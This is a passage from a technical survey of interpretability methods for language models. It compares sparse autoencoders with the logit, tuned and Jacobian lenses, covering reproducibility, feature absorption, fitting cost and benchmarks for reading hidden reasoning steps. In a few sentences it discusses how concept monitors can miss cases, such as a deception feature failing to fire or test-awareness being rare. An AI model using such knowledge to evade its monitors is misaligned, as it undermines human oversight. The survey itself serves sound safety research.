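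Lee and colleagues tested both the input and output sides on SAEs for four small models, using lists of 25 tokens per feature. For the output side, they increased each feature's activation on neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens whose rank rose most. The logit lens had listed 12.6% of these tokens in GPT-2 Small and 6.1% in Gemma-3-270M, compared with 15.2% and 10.6% for Query Lens. The other two models showed smaller gains. Query Lens's advantage grew with the number of layers between the feature and the output. For the input side, they measured the share of the tokens that most strongly activated a feature that were on its list. This share rose from 7.8% to 39.3% in GPT-2 Small and from 1.7% to 14.1% in Gemma-3-1B.

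The gain is large on the input side but modest on the output side. Even with Query Lens, a feature's list leaves out most of the tokens the feature promotes. Changing the feature's strength in the running model and comparing the outputs did almost as well in some models, though the result depended on the size of the change. The tuned lens did worse than Query Lens in every model, probably because it was trained on whole activations, which look quite different from a single feature.

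The input and output sides also gave different words. In GPT-2 Small, the input-side list contained 39.3% of the tokens that activated a feature but only 2.0% of those it promoted. A name taken from one side can therefore describe the other poorly, so a person who reads "food" next to a feature needs to know which side the name came from.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If an SAE recovers the model's own concepts, training it again should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed that set their starting weights differed.

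The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They matched the features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

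How much SAEs agree with each other depends heavily on how they are trained. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap. Longer training also increased agreement. Larger dictionaries agreed less, though we would expect them to agree more if size were bringing them closer to a single true list.

Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, though their interpretability scores were lower on average. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other SAE was unrelated. Any single SAE is therefore likely to miss concepts that another run would have found.

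Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many models and SAE designs, the features that reappeared in other runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The other features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that different runs can find the same low-dimensional subspace but represent it with different directions. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the same plane as $(0.707,\ 0.707)$ and $(0.707,\ -0.707)$, but no direction in one pair matches any in the other.

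This makes seed dependence less of a problem when the goal is to account for most of an activation. It helps less when the concept of interest is rare, as "the model suspects a test" might be.

The shared fraction also depends on what counts as the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that even when both SAEs rebuild activations perfectly, two features can have identical directions and never fire on the same text, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. Paulo and Belrose compared only directions, so their percentages might differ under another definition.

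Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that much of the agreement between training runs comes from features that copy single neurons. They studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 features of a 32,000-feature transcoder had a close match in another training run, and about 7,600 of those were near copies of single neurons in the MLP. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and a little under half of those were neuron copies. The residual stream has no neurons to copy, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to SAEs trained there. Still, it casts doubt on the view that only a learned dictionary could discover stable features.

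### Is there a right size for the dictionary?

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning unique, complete, and made of concepts that don't divide further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

If a feature from the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one, adding it to the smaller SAE usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the feature captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were of this kind. One fired on the phrase "make sure". On text containing that phrase, the smallest SAE's error rose by about twice as much as the larger one's.

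Other features in the larger SAEs only repackaged what the smaller ones already had, sometimes by merging several of their features. The sparsity penalty encourages this merging. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary gives a sparser description, but it doesn't show that colour and shape are separate.

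To see how common such compounds are, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs. It broke "Albert Einstein" into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so they probably miss some of what the "Einstein" feature represents. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. For the spider prompt, that might mean a dictionary large enough to separate spiders from insects but not so large that it has a different feature for each species.

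### When a feature fails to fire

Splitting is fairly harmless if people can see it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that one SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone interested in the letter can use both features.

They also found a less visible problem, in which a specific feature had absorbed part of a more general one. In another SAE for the same model, a feature fired on tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included a "starts with S" component. When they removed that component, the "short" feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

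The loss encourages the "starts with S" feature to stay off when the word is "short". Suppose the activation for "short" is $p + c$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, $p$ stands for "starts with S", and $c$ stands for whatever else is specific to "short". A dictionary with $p$ and $c$ needs two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the activation equally well with a single feature at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This lowers the penalty, and under a TopK rule it uses one fewer of the allowed active features, but it requires the feature for $p$ to stay off whenever "short" appears.

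Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts whose true directions they knew. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They then found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

When a feature doesn't fire, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. A feature for "animals" might fire for cats and dogs but not for spiders, because a "spider" feature has absorbed part of the "animals" direction. This problem would be most serious for a feature meant to flag deception, since the feature may miss the cases that nobody thought to check.

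A concept can also be missing because the SAE never rebuilt that part of the activation. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, making the dictionary 128 times larger reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, with diminishing improvements towards the end. A common way to measure how much this error harms the model's predictions is to replace the original activation with the rebuilt one and let the model continue. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the resulting model as a proxy for the original. With the largest dictionary, the proxy recovered 98% of the difference in prediction loss between deleting the activation and leaving it intact. The remaining 2% can still be a substantial loss, because deleting a whole layer's activation is so destructive.

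A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the SAE kept what matters to the model's behaviour. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's study, transcoders rebuilt the MLP's output more accurately than a small set of its most active neurons did. But once a simple linear correction was added, the neurons better preserved the model's predictions. Evidently, some of what the transcoders learned to rebuild made little difference to the model's behaviour.

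### Do SAE features beat plain classifiers?

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task, classification. They collected 113 yes-or-no problems, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. Some classifiers used up to 128 SAE features as input, while others used the raw activation with standard methods such as logistic regression. For each problem, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data and checked whether including the SAE classifiers among the candidates improved performance on separate test data.

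With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 problems, and average performance dropped slightly. SAEs also brought no average gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, conditions that should have favoured a small set of meaningful features. They did not help when some training labels were wrong, and they often generalised worse to altered text.

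An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed that such a result can arise when the SAE classifiers use more of the prompt than the baselines do. SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of problems when both used only the last token. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use features from the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use the whole prompt too.

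Later SAEs have narrowed the gap. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) add a learned linear transformation before and after the dictionary. Their SAE beats other SAEs and raw activations on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. They write that improved SAEs have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues, but describe their own gains on the benchmark built from that study as marginal. They also acknowledge that supervised methods remain better on other benchmarks at detecting concepts, steering models and locating the variables a model computes with.

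A simple classifier made of SAE features can still be useful because a person can inspect it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) built a toxicity filter from features that fired more often on toxic text than on clean text, and reports that the filter worked well without further training.

The defence of SAEs that seems most relevant to hidden concepts comes from Peng and colleagues (2026). As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises it, SAEs may lose to supervised methods on concepts chosen in advance but are good at finding concepts that nobody had specified. To train a classifier for "spider", someone has to suspect a spider and collect examples, which an SAE doesn't require. Kantamneni and colleagues, who say that they don't mean their results as a wholesale critique, found an SAE feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences and disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of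 those labels were wrong. Logistic regression also revealed the same errors, but a classifier yields only one direction, for the property it was trained on, while an SAE offers many directions to look through.

### Concepts without a word

An SAE can also find things that no readout limited to vocabulary tokens could name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that models track information such as a word's part of speech and the length of a line in characters. A model needs this information to write well but rarely needs to output "adverb" or "43". The information may therefore lie in directions that barely affect token scores, where Wendler and colleagues found most of Llama-2's middle-layer activations. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, which encourages it to learn features for these directions too, and most SAE features do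 lie outside the set of activations that the Jacobian lens describes.

Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had features for adverbs of frequency and for percent signs after numbers. Other features correspond to concepts that take a phrase to name. In Llama-3.1-8B, *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that responds to the parts of sewing patterns that specify how a garment looks, especially its sleeves and neckline. A ranked list of single tokens might show "sleeve" and "collar", and the reader would have to guess the rest.

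Shabalin and Piotrowski studied one simple case, common two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, they searched transcoders for the best feature and looked at the text on which it fired most strongly. For 75.6% of the phrases, that feature fired on the phrase itself, while the best single neuron almost never did. So even if many stable features are copies of neurons, a learned dictionary adds fine distinctions that individual neurons don't make.

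The training objective also determines what an SAE misses. It favors features that explain a large share of the activation, whether or not the model uses that share. In the toy example, the SAE discarded the 0.1 on the first coordinate because it was small, regardless of whether a later layer depended on it.

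## How does the Jacobian lens work?

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, defines directions by their effect on the model's later output rather than by how much of the activation they explain. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, but before applying the unembedding, it multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates what the remaining layers usually do.

### What a Jacobian records

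Query Lens uses the Jacobian of each later step separately, while the J-lens uses the Jacobian of all the remaining layers together. This Jacobian is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i of the final vector changes as number $j$ of a middle-layer activation changes. For OLMo 3 32B, which has 5,120 numbers per token, the table has about 26 million entries.

The entries depend on the prompt, because the later layers treat the same change differently in different contexts. Take the toy model again, and suppose that prompt A asks how many legs the animal has. Its Jacobian at the middle layer is

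$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand column is for the coordinate where this layer stores "spider". Raising that coordinate by 0.1 raises the final score of "spider" by 0.14. It also raises the score of "eight" by 0.08, because in this prompt a spider implies the answer "eight".

Prompt B asks how many sections the animal's body has. The answer is two, so a stronger "spider" counts against "eight":

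$$J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{J_A + J_B}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.0 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the activation $h = (0.1,\ 0.9)$ by the average gives $(0.9,\ 0.02)$, which softmax turns into about 71% "spider". The logit lens gave 69% "eight" for the same activation. $J_A$ alone would give $(1.26,\ 0.74)$, or 63% "spider", because the leg question raises the score of "eight". In the average, this increase from prompt A cancels the decrease from prompt B, leaving the effect that both prompts share, in which this coordinate promotes "spider". We chose the numbers to make the cancellation exact, but in a real model some context-specific effects will survive.

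### The definition

In the real lens, Gurnee and colleagues average over many prompts and also over token positions. For layer $\ell$, the matrix is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\ t,\ t' \geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position where we change the activation, and $t'$ is the position where we measure the effect on the final residual stream. Since attention only carries information forward, $t'$ is either $t$ itself or a later position. The readout is

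$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about an attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, confirmed that the two lenses then give identical outputs. It also compared the computed derivatives with the effect of perturbing the network, and the largest relative error was below one part in a million.

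This definition removes the logit lens's dependence on coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the algebra. If a matrix $M$ changes the coordinates of layer $\ell$ and the later layers undo the change, the activation becomes $Mh_\ell$ and the Jacobian becomes $J_\ell M^{-1}$. Their product is still $J_\ell h_\ell$, so the readout stays the same.

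### Why later positions count

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work, explains the role of later positions with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". He says a model retrieves many facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches the surname, before the text shows which fact it will need. The activation at "Jordan" therefore already contains "basketball", although that word is very unlikely to come next and only becomes likely a few tokens later. An average that includes effects on later positions can pick up this delayed influence, while a readout based only on the next token would mostly miss it.

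Gurnee and colleagues also built versions of the lens that count only effects on the current position or only effects on later ones. They describe their results as fairly consistent across these choices. Nanda interprets the same tests differently. The current-position version beat the logit lens only mildly, so he attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to effects on later positions. He adds that the tests may undervalue the current-position version because they counted finding a concept at any layer as a success, and many intermediate concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens also works well.

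### Fitting the matrix

Fitting requires the model's weights and some ordinary text, but no labels. For each sequence of text, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate $i$ of the final vector and run a backward pass, the same operation that computes derivatives during training. Starting from coordinate $i$ at all positions at once, it returns the derivative of their sum with respect to every earlier activation.
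3. Average these derivatives over the source positions $t$. This gives row $i$ of the matrix, for every layer at once.
4. Repeat for every coordinate. OLMo 3 32B would need 5,120 backward passes for each sequence.

Averaging the resulting matrices over all sequences gives $J_\ell$. By default, Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens (128,000 tokens in total) from text that resembles the model's training data. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose trained each of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens.

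The backward pass adds up the effects on all target positions, whereas the definition averages them. Anthropic's reference code, *jacobian-lens*, documents this, and Murphy and Brostow use the sum in their version of the formula. The difference doesn't affect the readout, because the sum is a constant multiple of the average over all pairs of positions (64.5 times for 128-token sequences), and the normalisation before the unembedding removes any constant factor.

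Several other choices matter a little. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measure effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. They suggest that the last layer mainly adjusts next-token predictions and carries less meaning. Another variant holds the attention pattern fixed, so a change in the activation can alter what information attention carries forward but not which positions it draws on. This can strengthen the effect of removing a concept's direction. Taking the median over prompts instead of the mean, or leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, changed little.

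Other researchers have modified the matrix. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for eight open models, pairs each J-lens with an "R-lens". The R-lens uses the same averaging but changes the backward pass to follow the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace an output back to its causes. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis on LessWrong, adds a multiple of the identity matrix, giving $J_\ell + \lambda I$, which mixes the J-lens with the logit lens. In GPT-2-medium, the raw Jacobian amplified some directions about ten times as much as the residual stream does, which favoured grammar and punctuation over content words. Adding the identity made the readouts agree more often with the model's next token at every layer. But the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, so this doesn't necessarily make it better at finding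 intermediates.

### Why a derivative doesn't skip ahead

Like the Jacobian lens, the tuned lens multiplies the activation by a matrix for each layer, but it tends to return the model's answer instead of the intermediate concept. Nanda's explanation is that a map fitted to the model's output captures whatever usually accompanies a concept. If a model that represents "basketball" usually goes on to compute related concepts, the fitted map will include those too. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of strengthening the concept by an infinitesimal amount, too little to trigger the further computation.

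Suppose a later layer looks up the number of legs only when the strength $s$ of "spider" is above 0.5, and the lookup adds $\max(0,\ s - 0.5)$ to the score of "eight". In text unrelated to spiders, $s$ is 0, so a tiny increase in $s$ has no effect and the derivative is 0. In text about spiders, where $s$ is, say, 0.9, the lookup adds 0.4 and the derivative is 1. If one context in a thousand is about spiders, the average derivative is 0.001.

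If we instead fit a straight line to the same data, its slope in $s$ depends only on the difference between contexts with spiders and contexts without them. The score of "eight" rises by 0.4 when $s$ rises by 0.9, so the slope is about 0.44, however rare spiders are. The fitted map therefore includes almost all of the lookup, which the average derivative nearly leaves out.

Nanda's argument depends on the averaging as well as the derivative. On a prompt about a spider's legs, even an infinitesimal change passes through the lookup, as the 0.8 in $J_A$ shows. Averaging removes the lookup because most text doesn't use it. By the same reasoning, a computation that runs in nearly every context would remain in the average.

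### One direction for each token

The score that the lens gives to a token is an inner product between the activation and a fixed direction. Apart from the normalisation, the scores are $W_U J_\ell h_\ell$, so each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token. These rows are the J-lens vectors. If $u_w$ is the unembedding row for token $w$, its J-lens vector is

$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

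and the exact score is $\langle v_w, h_\ell\rangle / r$, where $r$ is the scaling factor from the normalisation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives this form for models with the common RMS normalisation, whose fixed weights can go into $u_w$.

In the toy model, the J-lens vectors are $(0,\ 1.0)$ for "spider" and $(0.2,\ 0)$ for "eight". The vector for "spider" points in the same direction as feature 1 of the sparse autoencoder. We had to name that feature by looking at text, whereas the J-lens vector is already labeled because it comes from the unembedding row for "spider". The method therefore only gives vectors for concepts with a single-token name, though researchers have since proposed extensions to longer phrases.

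A J-lens vector is also a natural direction for editing an activation because, on average over contexts, a small change along $v_w$ raises the final score of token $w$ more than any other change of the same size. Since this is an average, whether the direction matters on a particular prompt must be tested on that prompt.

Different models also arrange their J-lens vectors similarly. Murphy and Brostow compared 23 open language models from five families, scoring how similarly each pair arranged the same 1,456 words. Between families, the score averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 late in the network, while shuffling the words brought it to almost zero. The unembeddings alone scored 0.64, so similarity between them accounts for much of the late-layer similarity, but not all of it.

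### The J-space

A model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so there are usually many ways to combine J-lens vectors to produce any given activation. Breaking an activation down into J-lens vectors is therefore informative only if we limit how many we use. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are a weighted sum of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where $k$ is usually no more than 25.

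Each choice of $k$ vectors spans a cone, and the J-space is all of these cones together. Despite its name, it isn't a vector space, because adding two of its members can give a sum that needs more than $k$ vectors and so lies outside it. In the toy model with $k = 1$, the cones are two rays from the origin, one along $(0, 1)$ and the other along $(1, 0)$. The activation $(0.1,\ 0.9)$ lies on neither ray. Its nearest point in the J-space is $(0,\ 0.9)$, which is called its J-space component, and the remainder is $(0.1,\ 0)$.

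Checking every choice of 25 vectors from a real vocabulary would take far too long, so Gurnee and colleagues use an approximate method called gradient pursuit. It first picks the J-lens vector that best matches the activation. It then adjusts the strengths of the vectors chosen so far to reduce the error, and adds the vector that best matches what is left. This continues until it has $k$ vectors.

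Gradient pursuit usually produces a less repetitive selection than the ranked list. If "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" have nearly parallel vectors, all three can appear at the top of the ranking. Once gradient pursuit has chosen one of them, the others account for little of what remains, so it can choose a different concept next.

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many vectors are active at once by adding them one at a time until the next one improved the fit less than random directions did. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the typical number levelled off at about 25. These vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance in activations than the random directions did. Most of the activation lies outside the J-space, so the toy activation, which is almost entirely "spider", is very unrealistic by this measure.

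Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas, because several can relate to the same topic. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", which together seem to represent one general topic. With lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far appeared in the readout in at least one middle layer, but only one or two appeared at any single layer.

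Breaking an activation into J-lens vectors also assumes that the model writes along the same directions the lens uses to read. The basic readout doesn't need this assumption. The derivation of the lens justifies using these vectors to read, but gradient pursuit treats the activation as a sum of them. The reading and writing directions can differ, as with "cat" and "happy". Murphy and Brostow's algebra shows where this could matter. Stretching a layer's coordinates and undoing the stretch later leaves the readout unchanged but changes the angles between J-lens vectors, so it can change which activations belong to the J-space.

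### Which layers the lens can read

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the model just counted. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress. In the last few layers, the lens showed the next token of the output instead.

This pattern is general enough that Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into three bands, using a scale from 0 to 100 for the layers. The lens shows little before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, in what they call the workspace layers, it shows abstract concepts. In the motor layers after that, it mostly shows the token the model is about to produce.

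They place the boundaries by looking for layers where several measurements change together. One compares how J-lens vectors are arranged in different layers, by checking whether pairs of tokens that are close together in one layer are also close in another. Layers within a band match each other well, and layers in different bands match less. Four further measurements show how the readouts themselves change:

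| Measurement | Before about layer 38 | Workspace layers | Motor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top-ranked token is the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest | Hardly at all | Clearly | Less again |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions | About as often as chance | Much more often | Falls back towards chance |
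| How many dimensions the J-lens vectors occupy | Few | Most | More still |

Persistence across positions is perhaps the most informative of these, because a topic or a plan can last for a whole sentence, while a next-token prediction should change with every word.

All of these measurements depend on the J-lens, so the early boundary could reflect a failure of the lens instead of a change in the model. To test this without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and replaced the input vector for the country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They varied the proportions and recorded where the activation lay between those for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's.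 This suggests that something in the model does change at that depth, but it doesn't establish that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

The exact boundaries are less reliable than the overall pattern, because Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers, which makes the changes look sharper than they are, and found a more gradual transition in some models. Still, the middle of the network seems a reasonable place to look in other models. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the method to a version of the spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, avoids searching for the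 best layer by always reading at two-thirds of the model's depth.

### Other readouts that use Jacobians

Before the J-lens, Hernandez and colleagues used averaged Jacobians to describe how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. They averaged over a few examples of one relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. The resulting map turns the model's representation of "Miles Davis" into "trumpet".

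This kind of map keeps the step that the J-lens is meant to average away. If we averaged only over prompts like A, which all ask about legs, the push towards "eight" would remain. Such a map is useful for studying how a model recalls the number of legs, but each relation needs its own map, and the researcher has to choose the relation beforehand. The J-lens averages over unrelated text, so one matrix per layer works for any concept with a one-token name.

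Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes a "detached Jacobian" for one particular input instead of averaging. It reproduces the model's output on that input almost exactly, because the nonlinear parts of each layer are treated as constants when computing derivatives. For example, many models use the function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. At $x = 2$, the sigmoid is about 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we freeze the sigmoid at 0.881, the function becomes multiplication by 0.881, which gives the correct output at $x = 2$. The ordinary derivative at the same point is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182 instead of 1.762.

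The ordinary derivative predicts the effect of a change better than the frozen version does. If $x$ rises to 2.1, the true output is 1.871. The ordinary derivative also gives 1.871, but the frozen version gives 1.850. A detached Jacobian therefore describes how the model produced one output and becomes inaccurate even for slightly different inputs. The J-lens uses ordinary derivatives, which describe the effects of small changes, but applies them to the whole activation, so it only approximates the final vector.

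Golden tested the method on models with up to 70 billion parameters and found a relative error of around one in a million at standard numerical precision. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main directions in the detached Jacobian corresponded to words about bridges and the local geography, particularly the Golden Gate Bridge. But the method requires a new set of matrices for every prompt, one for each input token, so it provides no fixed direction for "bridge" that a researcher could look for in other text. The J-lens provides such directions in exchange for exactness on each prompt.

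### What it costs

Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass per activation coordinate for each sequence. For GPT-2-medium, which has 1,024 coordinates, *Anthropic's J-Lens* measured about 22 seconds per sequence on a single mid-range graphics processor. At that rate, the full 1,000 sequences would take between six and seven hours. The same backward passes cover all layers, so reading more layers adds little to the fitting time.

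Far fewer sequences are often enough. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on only 10 sequences beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data improved it modestly. The documentation for the reference code recommends about 100. Nanda's team used 25 for Qwen 3.6 27B. They also fitted a lens to a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four sequences and eight high-end processors. They tested this second lens only lightly, but it did reasonably well.

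Fitting the lens takes more data at early layers. In GPT-2-medium, the estimation error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. The error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sequences, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many sequences to match layer 20's precision. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

Reading is often described as cheap because it takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. But most of the work lies in scoring the whole vocabulary, which the logit lens also has to do. If $d$ is the number of coordinates, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $L$ the number of layers, reading one layer at one position adds roughly this fraction to the cost of running the model:

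$$\frac{2d^2 + 2dV}{24Ld^2} = \frac{d + V}{12Ld}$$

For GPT-2-medium, reading one layer takes about 17% as much compute as running the model, so reading all 24 layers takes about four times as much. The percentage is smaller for larger models because their vocabularies grow less than the rest of the model. With 80 layers, 8,192 coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it is below 2% per layer.

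Someone monitoring a model for particular concepts can compute the J-lens vectors for a list of words in advance and take inner products with only those vectors, not the whole vocabulary's. In GPT-2-medium, watching 1,000 words at five layers adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model. *Anthropic's J-Lens* warns against applying softmax to such a list, because softmax always divides 100% among the words it is given. If all the words concern violence, a question about the weather in London would still give some of them a high percentage, so a monitor should use the raw scores.

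## Which lens finds a hidden step most often?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on prompts whose hidden step they knew in advance. They used six sets of prompts:

- **Multi-step facts**, like the spider riddle.
- **Association**, where a short passage evokes a concept without naming it.
- **Multilingual** prompts, where the intermediate is an English word and the text is in another language.
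- **Order of operations**, where the intermediate is a partial result in a calculation.
- **Poetry**, where the model has read the first line of a couplet and the intermediate is the rhyme it is planning.
- **Typos**, where the intermediate is the correct spelling of a misspelled word.

Every intermediate is a single token. Each prompt is tested at one token position, the same for all three lenses. A lens recovers an intermediate at $k$ if it ranks the intermediate among its top $k$ tokens in at least one layer, and pass@k is the share of intermediates it recovers. The overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, so it doesn't depend on one choice of $k$. It is scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first gets 1.

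If the largest $k$ is $K$, an intermediate whose best rank is $r$ contributes roughly

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

or zero if $r$ is larger than $K$, and the area is the average contribution. With $K = 100$, for example, rank 1 is worth 1, rank 10 is worth 0.5 and rank 100 is worth nothing. Moving a word from rank 10 to rank 1 therefore counts as much as moving it from 100 to 10, which seems right for a list that people read from the top.

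The Jacobian lens had the largest area on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step facts and association, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the lenses read the activation at a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept. Training a lens to predict the output therefore doesn't train it to show the concept there.

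The scoring is lenient in two ways. A lens that shows "Mars" at a single layer gets the same credit as one that shows it at fifteen, although someone who didn't know the answer would have to guess which layer to believe. Wrong words lower the score only if they push the right one down the list, so the score doesn't measure false positives. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the comparison persuasive but wants more data on how often the J-lens shows concepts that aren't there.

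### Two readouts, layer by layer

On the Mars prompt, the J-lens showed "color" in the early workspace layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave only fragments below layer 58, and the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward.

The J-lens and the tuned lens may be detecting the same information in the early workspace layers. If the activation there represents only that the answer will be a colour, "color" describes it accurately, and "red" is a guess at the most likely colour.

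A calculation gives a stricter test, because its steps must happen in a fixed order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model must first get 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. For roughly the first third of the network, none of these numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. All three then rose in the ranking together, perhaps because the model was representing numbers in general. Their ranks separated around layer 71, where 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

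The order is hard to explain unless the lens is tracking the calculation, and a separate intervention showed that the same depths mattered to the answer. The timing is less precise because only 25 layers were sampled, so a gap of eight is about two readings. Nanda also cautions that the steps may overlap more than they appear to in the plot.

The logit lens does reasonably well on some of these tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the logit lens and the J-lens both showed "nine" and then "seven", though only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers. But when the model read the sequence of a fluorescent protein or a face drawn in text characters, the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts while the logit lens gave mostly noise. However, Gurnee and colleagues chose their side-by-side examples to illustrate how the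 other two lenses fail, so the examples don't show how often those lenses fail.

### The worst predictor of the next token

The order reversed when Gurnee and colleagues compared each readout with the model's actual next-token distribution. The tuned lens was closest at every depth, as we would expect from its training. The J-lens was furthest away through most of the network, behind the logit lens.

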